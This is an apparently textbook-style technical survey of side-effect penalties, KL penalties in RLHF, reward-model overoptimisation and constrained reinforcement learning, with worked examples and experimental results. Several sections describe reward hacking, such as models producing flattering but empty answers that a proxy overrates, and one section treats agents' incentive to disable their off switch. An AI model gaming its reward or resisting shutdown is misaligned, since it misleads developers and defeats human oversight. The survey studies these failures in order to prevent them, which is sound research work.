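Suppose a room contains ten vases, each whole or broken, which gives 1,024 combinations. Breaking one vase puts half of those combinations out of reach, for a deviation of 0.5. A second broken vase raises the deviation to 0.75 and a third to 0.875. Once five are broken, breaking the other five adds only about 0.03. The deviation grows with the damage, but by less each time, so an agent that has already broken several vases has little reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps using human feedback.

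### What a badly chosen baseline causes

The most obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, but this penalises the agent for irreversible changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a customer. The agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. When penalised using relative reachability with the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt, which stopped the customer from eating it. An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone.

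Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. In a second grid world, the agent receives a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so saving it counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalised for it at every step afterwards. The agent therefore took the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

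The stepwise baseline avoids both problems by comparing the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its last action. The penalty then applies to each change only once. To catch delayed damage, such as a vase breaking two steps after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt, the method also has to simulate both states forward with the agent doing nothing.

The table gives the results for discounted relative reachability. The third world is the box puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Performance without a penalty is measured on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the undesired behaviour.

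| World | Undesired behaviour | No penalty | Starting-state baseline | Never-acted baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the customer's dish | 0.8 | Fails | Works | Works |
| Vase | Puts the vase back on the belt | 0.98 | Works | Fails | Works |
| Box | Pushes the box into a corner | 0 | Works | Works | Works |

In the sushi and vase worlds, a badly chosen baseline made the agent behave worse than it did without a penalty. The stepwise baseline passed all three tests, but it works only if doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in the car adds nothing to the penalty.

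### The penalty needs a weight

A general penalty also has to allow the changes a task requires. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs, but an agent that crosses a room doesn't have to break the vase in its path. Suppose breaking the eggs and breaking the vase each cause a deviation of 0.5, the omelette earns a reward of 50, and walking through the vase saves 1. Any penalty weight between 2 and 100 protects the vase and permits the omelette. But if another shortcut through a vase causes the same deviation and saves 60, only a weight above 120 prevents it, and at that weight the agent no longer makes omelettes.

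Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each world and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences. That is reasonable for comparing baselines, but a designer who had such a score could train an agent on it directly and wouldn't need a general penalty.

### Attainable utility preservation

Checking the reachability of every state from every other is practical only in very small worlds. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by the agent's ability to achieve other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best return the agent could earn on the $i$-th of them after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, the reward is

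$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Breaking a factory machine changes the agent's ability to achieve every goal that involves the machine. The auxiliary rewards don't have to include the designer's true reward. In one box puzzle, five randomly generated rewards were enough to prevent the side effect, probably because an action that makes one goal harder often makes many others harder too.

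The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch, because the agent can achieve more by avoiding shutdown. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage useful changes.

In five grid worlds, the full method avoided every side effect that Turner and colleagues tested for. An ordinary agent failed in three of them, and relative reachability with the never-acted baseline failed in two. However, the full method's agent never finished when the penalty weight $\lambda$ was above 1. Reaching the goal earns 1 but ends the episode, which reduces the agent's ability to achieve every auxiliary goal to zero. The fraction in the formula is then 1, so finishing earns $1-\lambda$, which is negative at those weights.

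A simpler version of the method, which looks just one step ahead, left the off switch alone only at penalty weights above 1. With a discount of 0.996, an auxiliary reward of 1 per active step makes staying active forever worth 250. If the agent waits, it can still disable the switch one step later and get 249, so the formula counts disabling it now as a change of 1 instead of 250. Weights high enough to protect the switch were therefore too high for the agent to finish other tasks.

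### Results in SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried the method in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a large grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain coloured patterns, and destroying green patterns on the way does not affect its reward. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the final green cells with those that would have been there without the agent.

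Random reward functions defined on the full screen would have taken too long to learn, so the researchers trained a network to compress the screen into a single number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. The penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. The table compares the resulting agent with one trained by the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
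|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns, easy version | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A direct penalty on every cell that differed from its initial state reduced side effects in two of the tasks, but also lowered the reward. In the last task, where cells change on their own, the agent with that penalty usually earned no reward.

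Turner and colleagues tuned their settings only on the first task, so their results on the other tasks are some evidence that a weight can carry over to similar tasks. When they raised the final weight to 0.5 in the first task, the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. Using more than two auxiliary rewards worked poorly, and they couldn't explain why. The score covers only green cells, so we can't tell from it whether the method also protects things the researchers didn't think to measure. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still builds on the method, and describes the weight as a fixed setting that makes the agent more conservative at higher values.

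### The KL penalty

Developers of language models more often penalise a change in behaviour than a change in the world. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to score well on it. To limit the effect of errors in the reward model, they penalise departures from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this training. If $\pi(x)$ and $\pi_0(x)$ are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to answer $x$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

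$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

It is 0 if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight. The best policy is the reference probability times an exponential factor, renormalised so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

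*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that $\pi^*$ is optimal. Solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward gives $r(x) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves $\beta\ln Z - \beta D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is constant, and the second is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) compares this to updating a belief, with the reference model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

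Suppose the reference model produces an exploit, such as a flattering but empty answer, 1% of the time, and the reward model scores the exploit 3 and every other answer 0. With $\beta = 2$, the exploit's weight in the formula is $0.01 \times e^{1.5}$, or 0.045, against 0.99 for everything else, so the trained model produces it about 4% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ the share is 17%, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it is 80%. The exploit reaches half of all answers at a $\beta$ of about 0.65. The best policy changes smoothly with $\beta$, rather than jumping as it did in the earlier examples with fixed policies, but halving $\beta$ can still turn an occasional fault into the model's usual behaviour.

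The penalty also limits genuine improvements, because the formula contains only an answer's reward and its reference probability. Suppose 20% of the reference model's answers are good, 1% are exploits and the rest are ordinary. The reward model scores them 2, 3 and 0 respectively, but the true value of an exploit is 0.

| $\beta$ | Good answers | Exploits | Proxy reward | True reward | KL divergence |
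|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 39% | 3% | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 60% | 8% | 1.44 | 1.20 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 26% | 2.16 | 1.39 | 1.56 |
| 0.25 | 27% | 73% | 2.73 | 0.54 | 3.22 |

As the penalty weakens, the proxy reward keeps rising, but the true reward rises and then falls. The developer needs the true-reward column to find the best weight in the table.

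### Over-optimised reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the "gold" score instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its rankings, and then used those to train language models.

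The gold score first rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the score under reinforcement learning closely followed

$$d\,(a - b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The value of $a$ was about the same for reward models of every size, so $b$ determined how far training could go before the gold score fell. Larger reward models and more comparison data gave better gold scores. A larger language model gained less from the training but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence.

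Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend strongly on the training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty helps only by limiting how far the model moves, and the developer still needs some measure of true quality to choose the limit.

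The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on human preferences, when GPT-4 judges the answers.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

The exploit in the example scored only 3, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider very rare answers whose scores can have enormous errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. They prove that if the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while keeping its KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

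Suppose the chance that an answer from the reference model scores above $t$ is $1/t^2$. Answers scoring above a million occur once in a trillion. A policy that produces them once in 10,000 answers, and otherwise copies the reference model, raises its average score by at least 100. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.002, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of how much more likely the rare answers have become. Nearly all its answers are unchanged, so its true usefulness hardly changes. If the chance of exceeding $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, raising the average by 100 would require a KL divergence of at least 95.

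With heavy-tailed scores, $Z$ in the formula for the best policy is infinite at every value of $\beta$, so a stronger penalty doesn't solve the problem. Weakening the penalty can raise an answer's true usefulness without limit if that usefulness is light-tailed and has no upper limit, and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. Kwa and colleagues doubt that this independence holds in practice, and it doesn't hold in the table above, where the highest proxy scores go to worthless answers.

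They also tested two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for inputs that one of the models overrated found none that a policy could usefully exploit. Producing the best of these inputs 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out this failure, so it can't occur when a program scores answers as 0 or 1. Ordinary exploits are still possible, as the example with a maximum reward of 3 shows.

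### Penalising visited states

Small changes in behaviour at each step can add up to a very different result. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan) illustrates this with the simulated diabetes patient. It reverses the roles of health and cost in Pan and colleagues' experiment, so the proxy favours cheaper treatment and the true reward measures the patient's health. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses nearly the same actions as the original policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

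They therefore penalise changes in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, known as its occupancy measure. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $r$ across the states and actions of an acceptable base policy. They count a result as reward hacking only if training on the proxy makes the true reward lower than the base policy's. If $\Delta$ is a policy's gain over the base policy and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy, they prove that

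$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ is another measure of the distance between the two occupancy measures. Compared with KL divergence, it more heavily penalises states the base policy rarely visited. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 1.5 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the true reward has risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 9, the lower bound is −0.375 standard deviations, so the true reward may have fallen.

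The theorem also gives a penalty weight, $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which shrinks to zero as the correlation $r$ between the proxy and true rewards approaches 1. But the designer needs to know $r$ to calculate this weight. In the experiments, the researchers tried a range of weights and reported the true reward at the best one.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) |
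|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Each penalty prevented most of the harm. In the epidemic and glucose tasks, the penalty on actions gave almost no improvement over the base policy. The penalty on visited states and actions recovered most of the possible gain for glucose but little of it for the epidemic. This second penalty is harder to apply because nobody can calculate the occupancy measures directly, so a second network has to estimate the difference between them. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single answer, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language-model agents that use tools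 or hold longer conversations.

### Whether reasoning models keep the penalty

Papers from 2025 and 2026 on training reasoning models differ on whether to use a KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a training method based on GRPO, has no KL term, and *UloRL* (2025) follows it. *DeepTool* (2026) sets the penalty's weight to 0. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because the reference model and the model in training didn't both fit in the memory of two graphics processors.

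The penalty on distance from the reference model also slows learning. *APO* (2025), which trained models on text and images, found that removing it improved performance on a reasoning test for most of the training, because the model could move further from the reference. This agrees with the formula for the best policy under the penalty. Suppose the reference model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1. The best policy solves it about 96% of the time with a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$, but only 0.7% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$. If a program can check the answer reliably, a strong penalty mostly prevents the model from learning correct solutions.

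Removing the penalty can also do harm. In the same experiments, the model trained without it later got worse at reasoning and did worse on general tests throughout. The researchers attribute the decline to forgetting. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty and that a weight of only 0.0001 prevented this. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, keeps a weight of 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation.

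Other results suggest that the right weight depends on the task. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained with ordinary GRPO had similar average accuracy with the penalty (53.4%) and without it (54.0%). *GuirlVG* (2025) found that the performance of a model that locates items on a screen was highly sensitive to the weight. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different subjects need different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

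Some KL penalties limit how fast a model changes rather than how far it eventually moves from its starting point. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without such a penalty when reward came only at the end of a task. The penalty measured distance from the recent version of the model that had produced the training answers.

The effective weight of a KL penalty also depends on where the algorithm applies it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the standard method subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it separately to the training loss. GRPO divides the rewards for each group of answers to a prompt by their standard deviation, but it doesn't divide the penalty. If that standard deviation is 0.1, reward differences become ten times larger, and a $\beta$ of 0.04 restrains the model only as much as 0.004 would with the original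 rewards. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the original rewards, on prompts where the answers' scores differ least.

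## Constraints in place of fixed weights

A penalty weight sets how much reward an agent loses per unit of damage, which in turn affects how much damage it causes. Designers often know how much damage they can accept but not which weight would produce that amount. Constrained reinforcement learning lets them specify the acceptable amount, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weight.

### Stating a cap

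The standard form of the problem, which Altman set out in 1999, is the constrained Markov decision process. It keeps the reward and adds one or more costs, each with a cap. If $E(\pi)$ is a policy's expected return, $D(\pi)$ its expected total cost and $d$ the cap, the problem is

$$\max_\pi E(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi) \le d .$$

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) notes that linear programming can solve small tasks of this kind if the designer knows exactly how actions change the state. Larger tasks need approximate methods.

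Suppose a company wants its delivery robot to fall at most once per thousand runs. An engineer using a penalty weight would have to guess how many metres of progress a fall is worth, train the robot, count its falls and try again. An engineer using a cap assigns a cost of 1 to each run with a fall and 0 to any other run, so that the expected cost equals the fall rate, and sets the cap at 0.001. The cap also keeps its meaning when other parts of the reward change, whereas doubling the reward for progress halves the relative weight of a fixed penalty.

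However, setting a cap on a rare event is easier than measuring how often the event happens. If the robot falls at exactly the permitted rate, about 90% of batches of 100 runs contain no falls, and a batch with one fall gives an estimate ten times the permitted rate. The algorithm therefore has to average over many runs to determine whether the robot meets the cap.

### The Lagrangian method

The most common approach, the Lagrangian method, turns the cap into a penalty whose weight changes during training. This weight, $L$, is the multiplier. The agent maximises

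$$E(\pi) - L\,\big(D(\pi) - d\big).$$

For any fixed $L$, the part $Ld$ is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one that an ordinary penalty weight of $L$ would select. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the cost and updates the multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

$$L \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; L + \eta\,(D - d)\big).$$

The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the cap and falls while the cost is below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a "learned price of constraint violation".

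Of the earlier policies, A earns 10 and causes 4 units of damage, B earns 8 and causes 1, and C earns 5 and causes none. Suppose the cap is 2.5, the step size is 0.1, and the agent always finds the best policy for the current $L$.

| Round | $L$ | Best policy | Damage above or below the cap | Change in $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | +1.5 | +0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | A | +1.5 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 0.30 | A | +1.5 | +0.15 |
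| 4 | 0.45 | A | +1.5 | +0.15 |
| 5 | 0.60 | A | +1.5 | +0.15 |
| 6 | 0.75 | B | −1.5 | −0.15 |
| 7 | 0.60 | A | +1.5 | +0.15 |

From round 5 on, $L$ alternates between 0.60 and 0.75, on either side of the break-even weight of 2/3, and training alternates between A and B. Damage averages 2.5 and earnings average 9, the same as for a coin flip between the two policies. With a cap of 1.5, $L$ would rise by 0.25 under A and fall by 0.05 under B. Training would then settle into one round of A for every five of B, for an average damage of exactly 1.5. The method therefore finds the right proportions of A and B as well as the break-even weight, which tuning a fixed weight cannot do.

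The multiplier also gives the rate at which the best average earnings change with the cap. Near a cap of 2.5, that rate is 2/3 per unit of permitted damage, so tightening the cap to 2.4 would lower the best average earnings from 9 to about 8.93.

### Oscillation

Neither A nor B alone meets the cap exactly. If training stops after a round of A, the final policy causes 60% more damage than the cap allows. If it stops after a round of B, the policy is safe but earns 1 less than the cap permits. A step size of 0.01 narrows the range of $L$ to 0.660–0.675, but the policy still switches between A and B. To get the average that the method guarantees, the designer has to save both policies and choose between them at random.

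Neural networks that change gradually can oscillate too. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) describes costs and multipliers that rose and fell throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. The multiplier $L$ lags the cost because it adds up past violations. It keeps rising until the cost drops below the cap, and by then it is so high that the cost keeps falling. The paper's remedy is PID control, a standard engineering technique, which also responds to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing.

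Large swings can also disrupt learning. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) minimises a cost while requiring a minimum level of task success, which reverses the usual roles. An untrained agent can't meet that requirement, so the multiplier grows from the start, and the paper warns that many algorithms are especially sensitive to such large values. Later methods, including those in *ReLOAD* (2023) and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), aim to make the final policy converge, not only the average over training.

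### Limiting the cost of each update

In the example, the first five rounds all favour A, which breaks the cap. This is harmless in a simulator but could cause harm on a real robot. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) argues that a method should ideally respect the constraint throughout training.

Achiam and colleagues had proposed constrained policy optimisation for this purpose in 2017. Each update considers only policies close to the current one, with an average KL divergence of at most $\delta$. Among those whose estimated cost is under the cap, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward. Because the estimates can be wrong, the new policy may exceed the cap, but Achiam and colleagues prove that its discounted cost is at most

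$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action. This guarantee can be very loose. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it allows an excess of 140, although a cost of at most 1 per step can never add up to more than 100. Achiam and colleagues nevertheless report that the method enforced its constraints in simulated walking tasks.

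### Legged robots with three reward terms

Rewards for walking robots often have ten or more terms. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) report in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* that tuning the weights often takes several months. They kept only three terms, for following the commanded velocity, using little torque and moving smoothly, and turned the other requirements into 11 constraints. Some constraints cap how often something happens, such as a joint leaving its permitted range, while others cap an average, such as the average speed at which the feet slide along the ground. An engineer who wants the robot to lift its feet 10 centimetres can enter that number, and software can read the motors' limits from the robot's description file.

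Kim and colleagues trained controllers for seven simulated robots, six with four legs and one with two, weighing between 11 and 135 kilograms. They retuned only the torque weight for each robot, though they also adjusted some caps to the robot's size. When they doubled the weight on torque or smoothness for one robot, it did better on that term and still met every cap. In about 25 minutes of sensor data from running this robot outdoors, its joints exceeded their limits on position, speed and torque at most 0.7% of the time, against a cap of 2.5%.

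Their algorithm has no multiplier. It adds a logarithmic barrier, $\log(d - D)/t$, to the objective for each constraint, where $t$ is a constant. Differentiating this shows that the barrier acts as a penalty weight of

$$\frac{1}{t\,(d-D)} .$$

With $t = 100$, the weight is 0.1 when the cost is 0.1 below the cap, and 10 when it is 0.001 below. A cap that the robot easily meets therefore has little effect on training.

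Caps remove most of the work of choosing weights, but the algorithm that enforces them has its own settings, and the constant $t$ still needs tuning. With a cap of 0.35 on unwanted body movement, one robot averaged 0.24 at $t = 10$ and 0.32 at the standard setting, but 0.45 at $t = 1{,}000$, which exceeded the cap.

### Ending the reward after a violation

A simpler method reduces future reward when the robot breaks a limit. *CaT: Constraints as Terminations* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) calculates a termination probability $\delta$ at each step from the worst current violation. It is 0 if the robot is within all its limits, and grows with the violation up to a maximum that the designer sets. The algorithm then multiplies the reward for that step and all later steps by $1-\delta$. The simulated robot keeps moving, so it can learn how to recover.

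If the maximum $\delta$ is 0.25, three consecutive steps of the worst violation cut all later reward to 42% of its original value. The reward lost to a violation therefore depends on how much reward the agent can still expect. At $\delta = 0.25$, a violation removes 10 if the remaining reward is 40, and 1 if it is 4.

Chane-Sane and colleagues used more than 60 constraint terms to train Solo-12, a light four-legged robot. They set the maximum termination probability to 1 for collisions of the body or knees and for hard foot impacts. For the other constraints, it rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. On flat ground in simulation, the robot exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% under a rival method, and earned more reward. When the researchers set every maximum to 1, the robot learned nothing, because an untrained robot always breaks some limit and so it never received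 any reward.

On a real obstacle course, the robot succeeded in 79% of its attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. The researchers also made the task itself a constraint by limiting how far the robot's velocity could differ from the command. Success rose to 91%, but torque violations rose to 1.7%. Under the first setup, the robot often would not climb stairs sideways. Under the second, it was apparently more likely to follow a command that risked a violation.

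### How scaling the reward makes penalties cheaper

Scaling down the whole reward has a side effect, which Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, identified while training a four-legged robot with an arm for work on the Moon. Suppose the reward at each step is a task reward $r^+$ minus a penalty $\lambda\psi$ for power use. After a violation, the agent receives

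$$(1-\delta)\,r^+ - (1-\delta)\,\lambda\psi .$$

A violation shrinks the penalty by the same factor as the task reward. If a violent movement earns 3 for the task and has a power penalty of 5, its reward is −2 without a violation. The reward rises to −1.5 at $\delta = 0.25$ and to 0 at $\delta = 1$, so the largest violation gives the highest reward for that step. Power use and violations also tend to occur together, because power grows with the torque and speed that the constraints limit.

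The remedy is to make every reward term non-negative. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues replace the power penalty with a bonus for saving power, proportional to $e^{-\psi/\mu}$, where $\mu$ is a constant. The bonus is largest when the robot uses no power and shrinks towards 0 as power use grows. A violation can then only lower the total reward. This works for the same reason a survival bonus stops a walking robot from falling on purpose.

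Only the total reward has to be non-negative, as Chane-Sane and colleagues had already assumed, but making each term non-negative is an easy way to ensure this. The change doesn't restore the full incentive to save power during a violation, because the bonus shrinks too. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues argue from the formula alone and did not train a robot with ordinary penalties for comparison.

The table shows how often 5,000 simulated robots exceeded each constraint's limit on easy terrain. It compares them with robots trained without the soft limits, meaning those with a maximum termination probability below 1.

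| Limit | With soft limits | Without soft limits |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Joint speed | 0% | 4.89% |
| Body speed | 11.58% | 22.66% |
| Leg joints far from their normal posture | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Feet slipping | 2.52% | 4.27% |

The robots trained with the full set of limits had no falls, forbidden contacts or excessive foot impacts in 5,000 episodes. The true rate is therefore probably below 0.6 per thousand, which supports a cap of one per thousand, but only for that simulator and terrain.

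### Constraints for driving and language models

Constrained training has also spread to large models. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) combines the Lagrangian method with GRPO. Adding up the reward and the costs before normalising would distort the multipliers, as it distorts fixed weights. The cost of a rule that only 1% of attempts break varies little, so it would have little influence. Changing one multiplier would also change the number that the algorithm divides all the other terms by. Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise each term separately, as GDPO does, and apply the multipliers afterwards.

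They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan a car's route, and capped the rates of collisions, driving off the road and driving in the wrong direction at 1% each. The table gives results on difficult real scenes. The overall score combines safety, progress and comfort.

| Training | No collision at fault | Stayed on the road | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
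| GRPO, equal fixed weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| GRPO, fixed weights chosen from the starting model's faults | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Constrained, terms added before normalising | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Constrained, terms normalised separately | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

With fixed weights, the model made more progress but drove less safely than before training. The constrained versions were safer, but neither met the caps on these scenes. The better one left the road in 7.2% of them, and in 17% of artificial scenes designed to test recovery from mistakes. A multiplier responds to unsafe behaviour measured in training, so it can't guarantee the same rate in harder or unfamiliar conditions. The comparison covers only two sets of fixed weights, and better ones might have come closer.

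Using the overall score as the reward gave 0.612, below the starting model. That score drops to zero after any serious violation, so many attempts give the model nothing to learn from. Similarly, Solo-12 learned nothing when every limit was absolute.

In a second experiment, Girgis and colleagues trained language models on school maths problems. They rewarded brevity and made correctness and answer format constraints. A model with 7 billion parameters solved 88.7% of the problems, using 257 tokens on average. Under GDPO, which has fixed weights, it solved 76.8% with 127 tokens. The constraint stopped the model from giving up correct answers for shorter ones, which conditioned rewards also aim to prevent. A Lagrangian version of PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict returns, did about as well, solving 89.1% with 328 tokens.

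Chatbot developers can apply the same idea to safety. In 2023, Dai and colleagues proposed maximising the helpfulness of answers while keeping their expected harmfulness below a threshold, with a separate model to score each quality. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new algorithm on this problem, but with a language model of only 70 million parameters. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the threshold as it generates answers. The method calculates one multiplier and uses it to choose among complete answers. It can also use the multiplier to guide the choice of each token, but this removes the guarantee that expected harm stays below the threshold.

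### Averages, impossible caps and unlisted costs

A cap on expected cost limits only the average, so the mixture of A and B meets a cap of 2.5 despite its bad episodes. A chatbot with a low average harmfulness score could likewise give a few very harmful answers among many harmless ones. A designer can instead require that no more than one episode in a thousand exceed 2.5 units. No weight on damage could select policy D from the earlier example, but under this constraint it is the best choice in almost every episode, because it earns more than B and never exceeds the limit.

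Some caps are impossible to meet. If the cap is 0, the multiplier $L$ can never fall, because no cost is negative. *ReLOAD* points out that the agent then increasingly ignores its task. Suppose even the safest policy causes 0.01 units of damage by accident. With a step size of 0.1, $L$ rises by 0.001 every round without limit, so the agent would eventually give up any amount of earnings for a tiny reduction in damage. Kim and colleagues therefore set their strictest caps to small positive values.

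A cap can also conflict with the task in a way the designer overlooked. The lunar robot had a speed limit of 0.25 metres per second and 10 seconds to reach targets up to 2.5 metres away, so it could reach the most distant ones only by moving at the limit the whole time. It exceeded the limit 11.58% of the time. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues describe this as the intended behaviour of a soft limit, which the agent breaks when it expects to gain more reward than it loses. A strict limit would have put the most distant targets out of reach.

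Constraints don't protect a quantity that nobody listed. Its weight is still zero, and a cap on one kind of harm can push the agent towards another. A delivery robot with a cap on collisions might avoid the lobby by waiting in a doorway, where it blocks everyone else. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues retrained a legged robot after removing only its limit on leg posture. The time its legs spent outside that limit rose from 6.45% to 52.91%, although every other limit was still in force.

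## Choosing terms and weights, and testing them

With caps, a designer has fewer weights to choose but must still decide what to measure and how to weight the remaining terms. Most designers do this by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does, then adjust the terms or weights and retrain until the behaviour looks right.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. Eight of the research teams described their design process, and all eight had adjusted a weighted sum by hand until the agent learned a satisfactory policy.

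### Thirty practitioners and a small grid

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward, giving each an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The participants were 17 doctoral students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher, so the results apply more to trained newcomers than to senior engineers.

The grid has food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step and can eat only if it is not thirsty. It counts as hungry unless it ate on the previous step. The goal is to avoid being hungry for as many steps as possible. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

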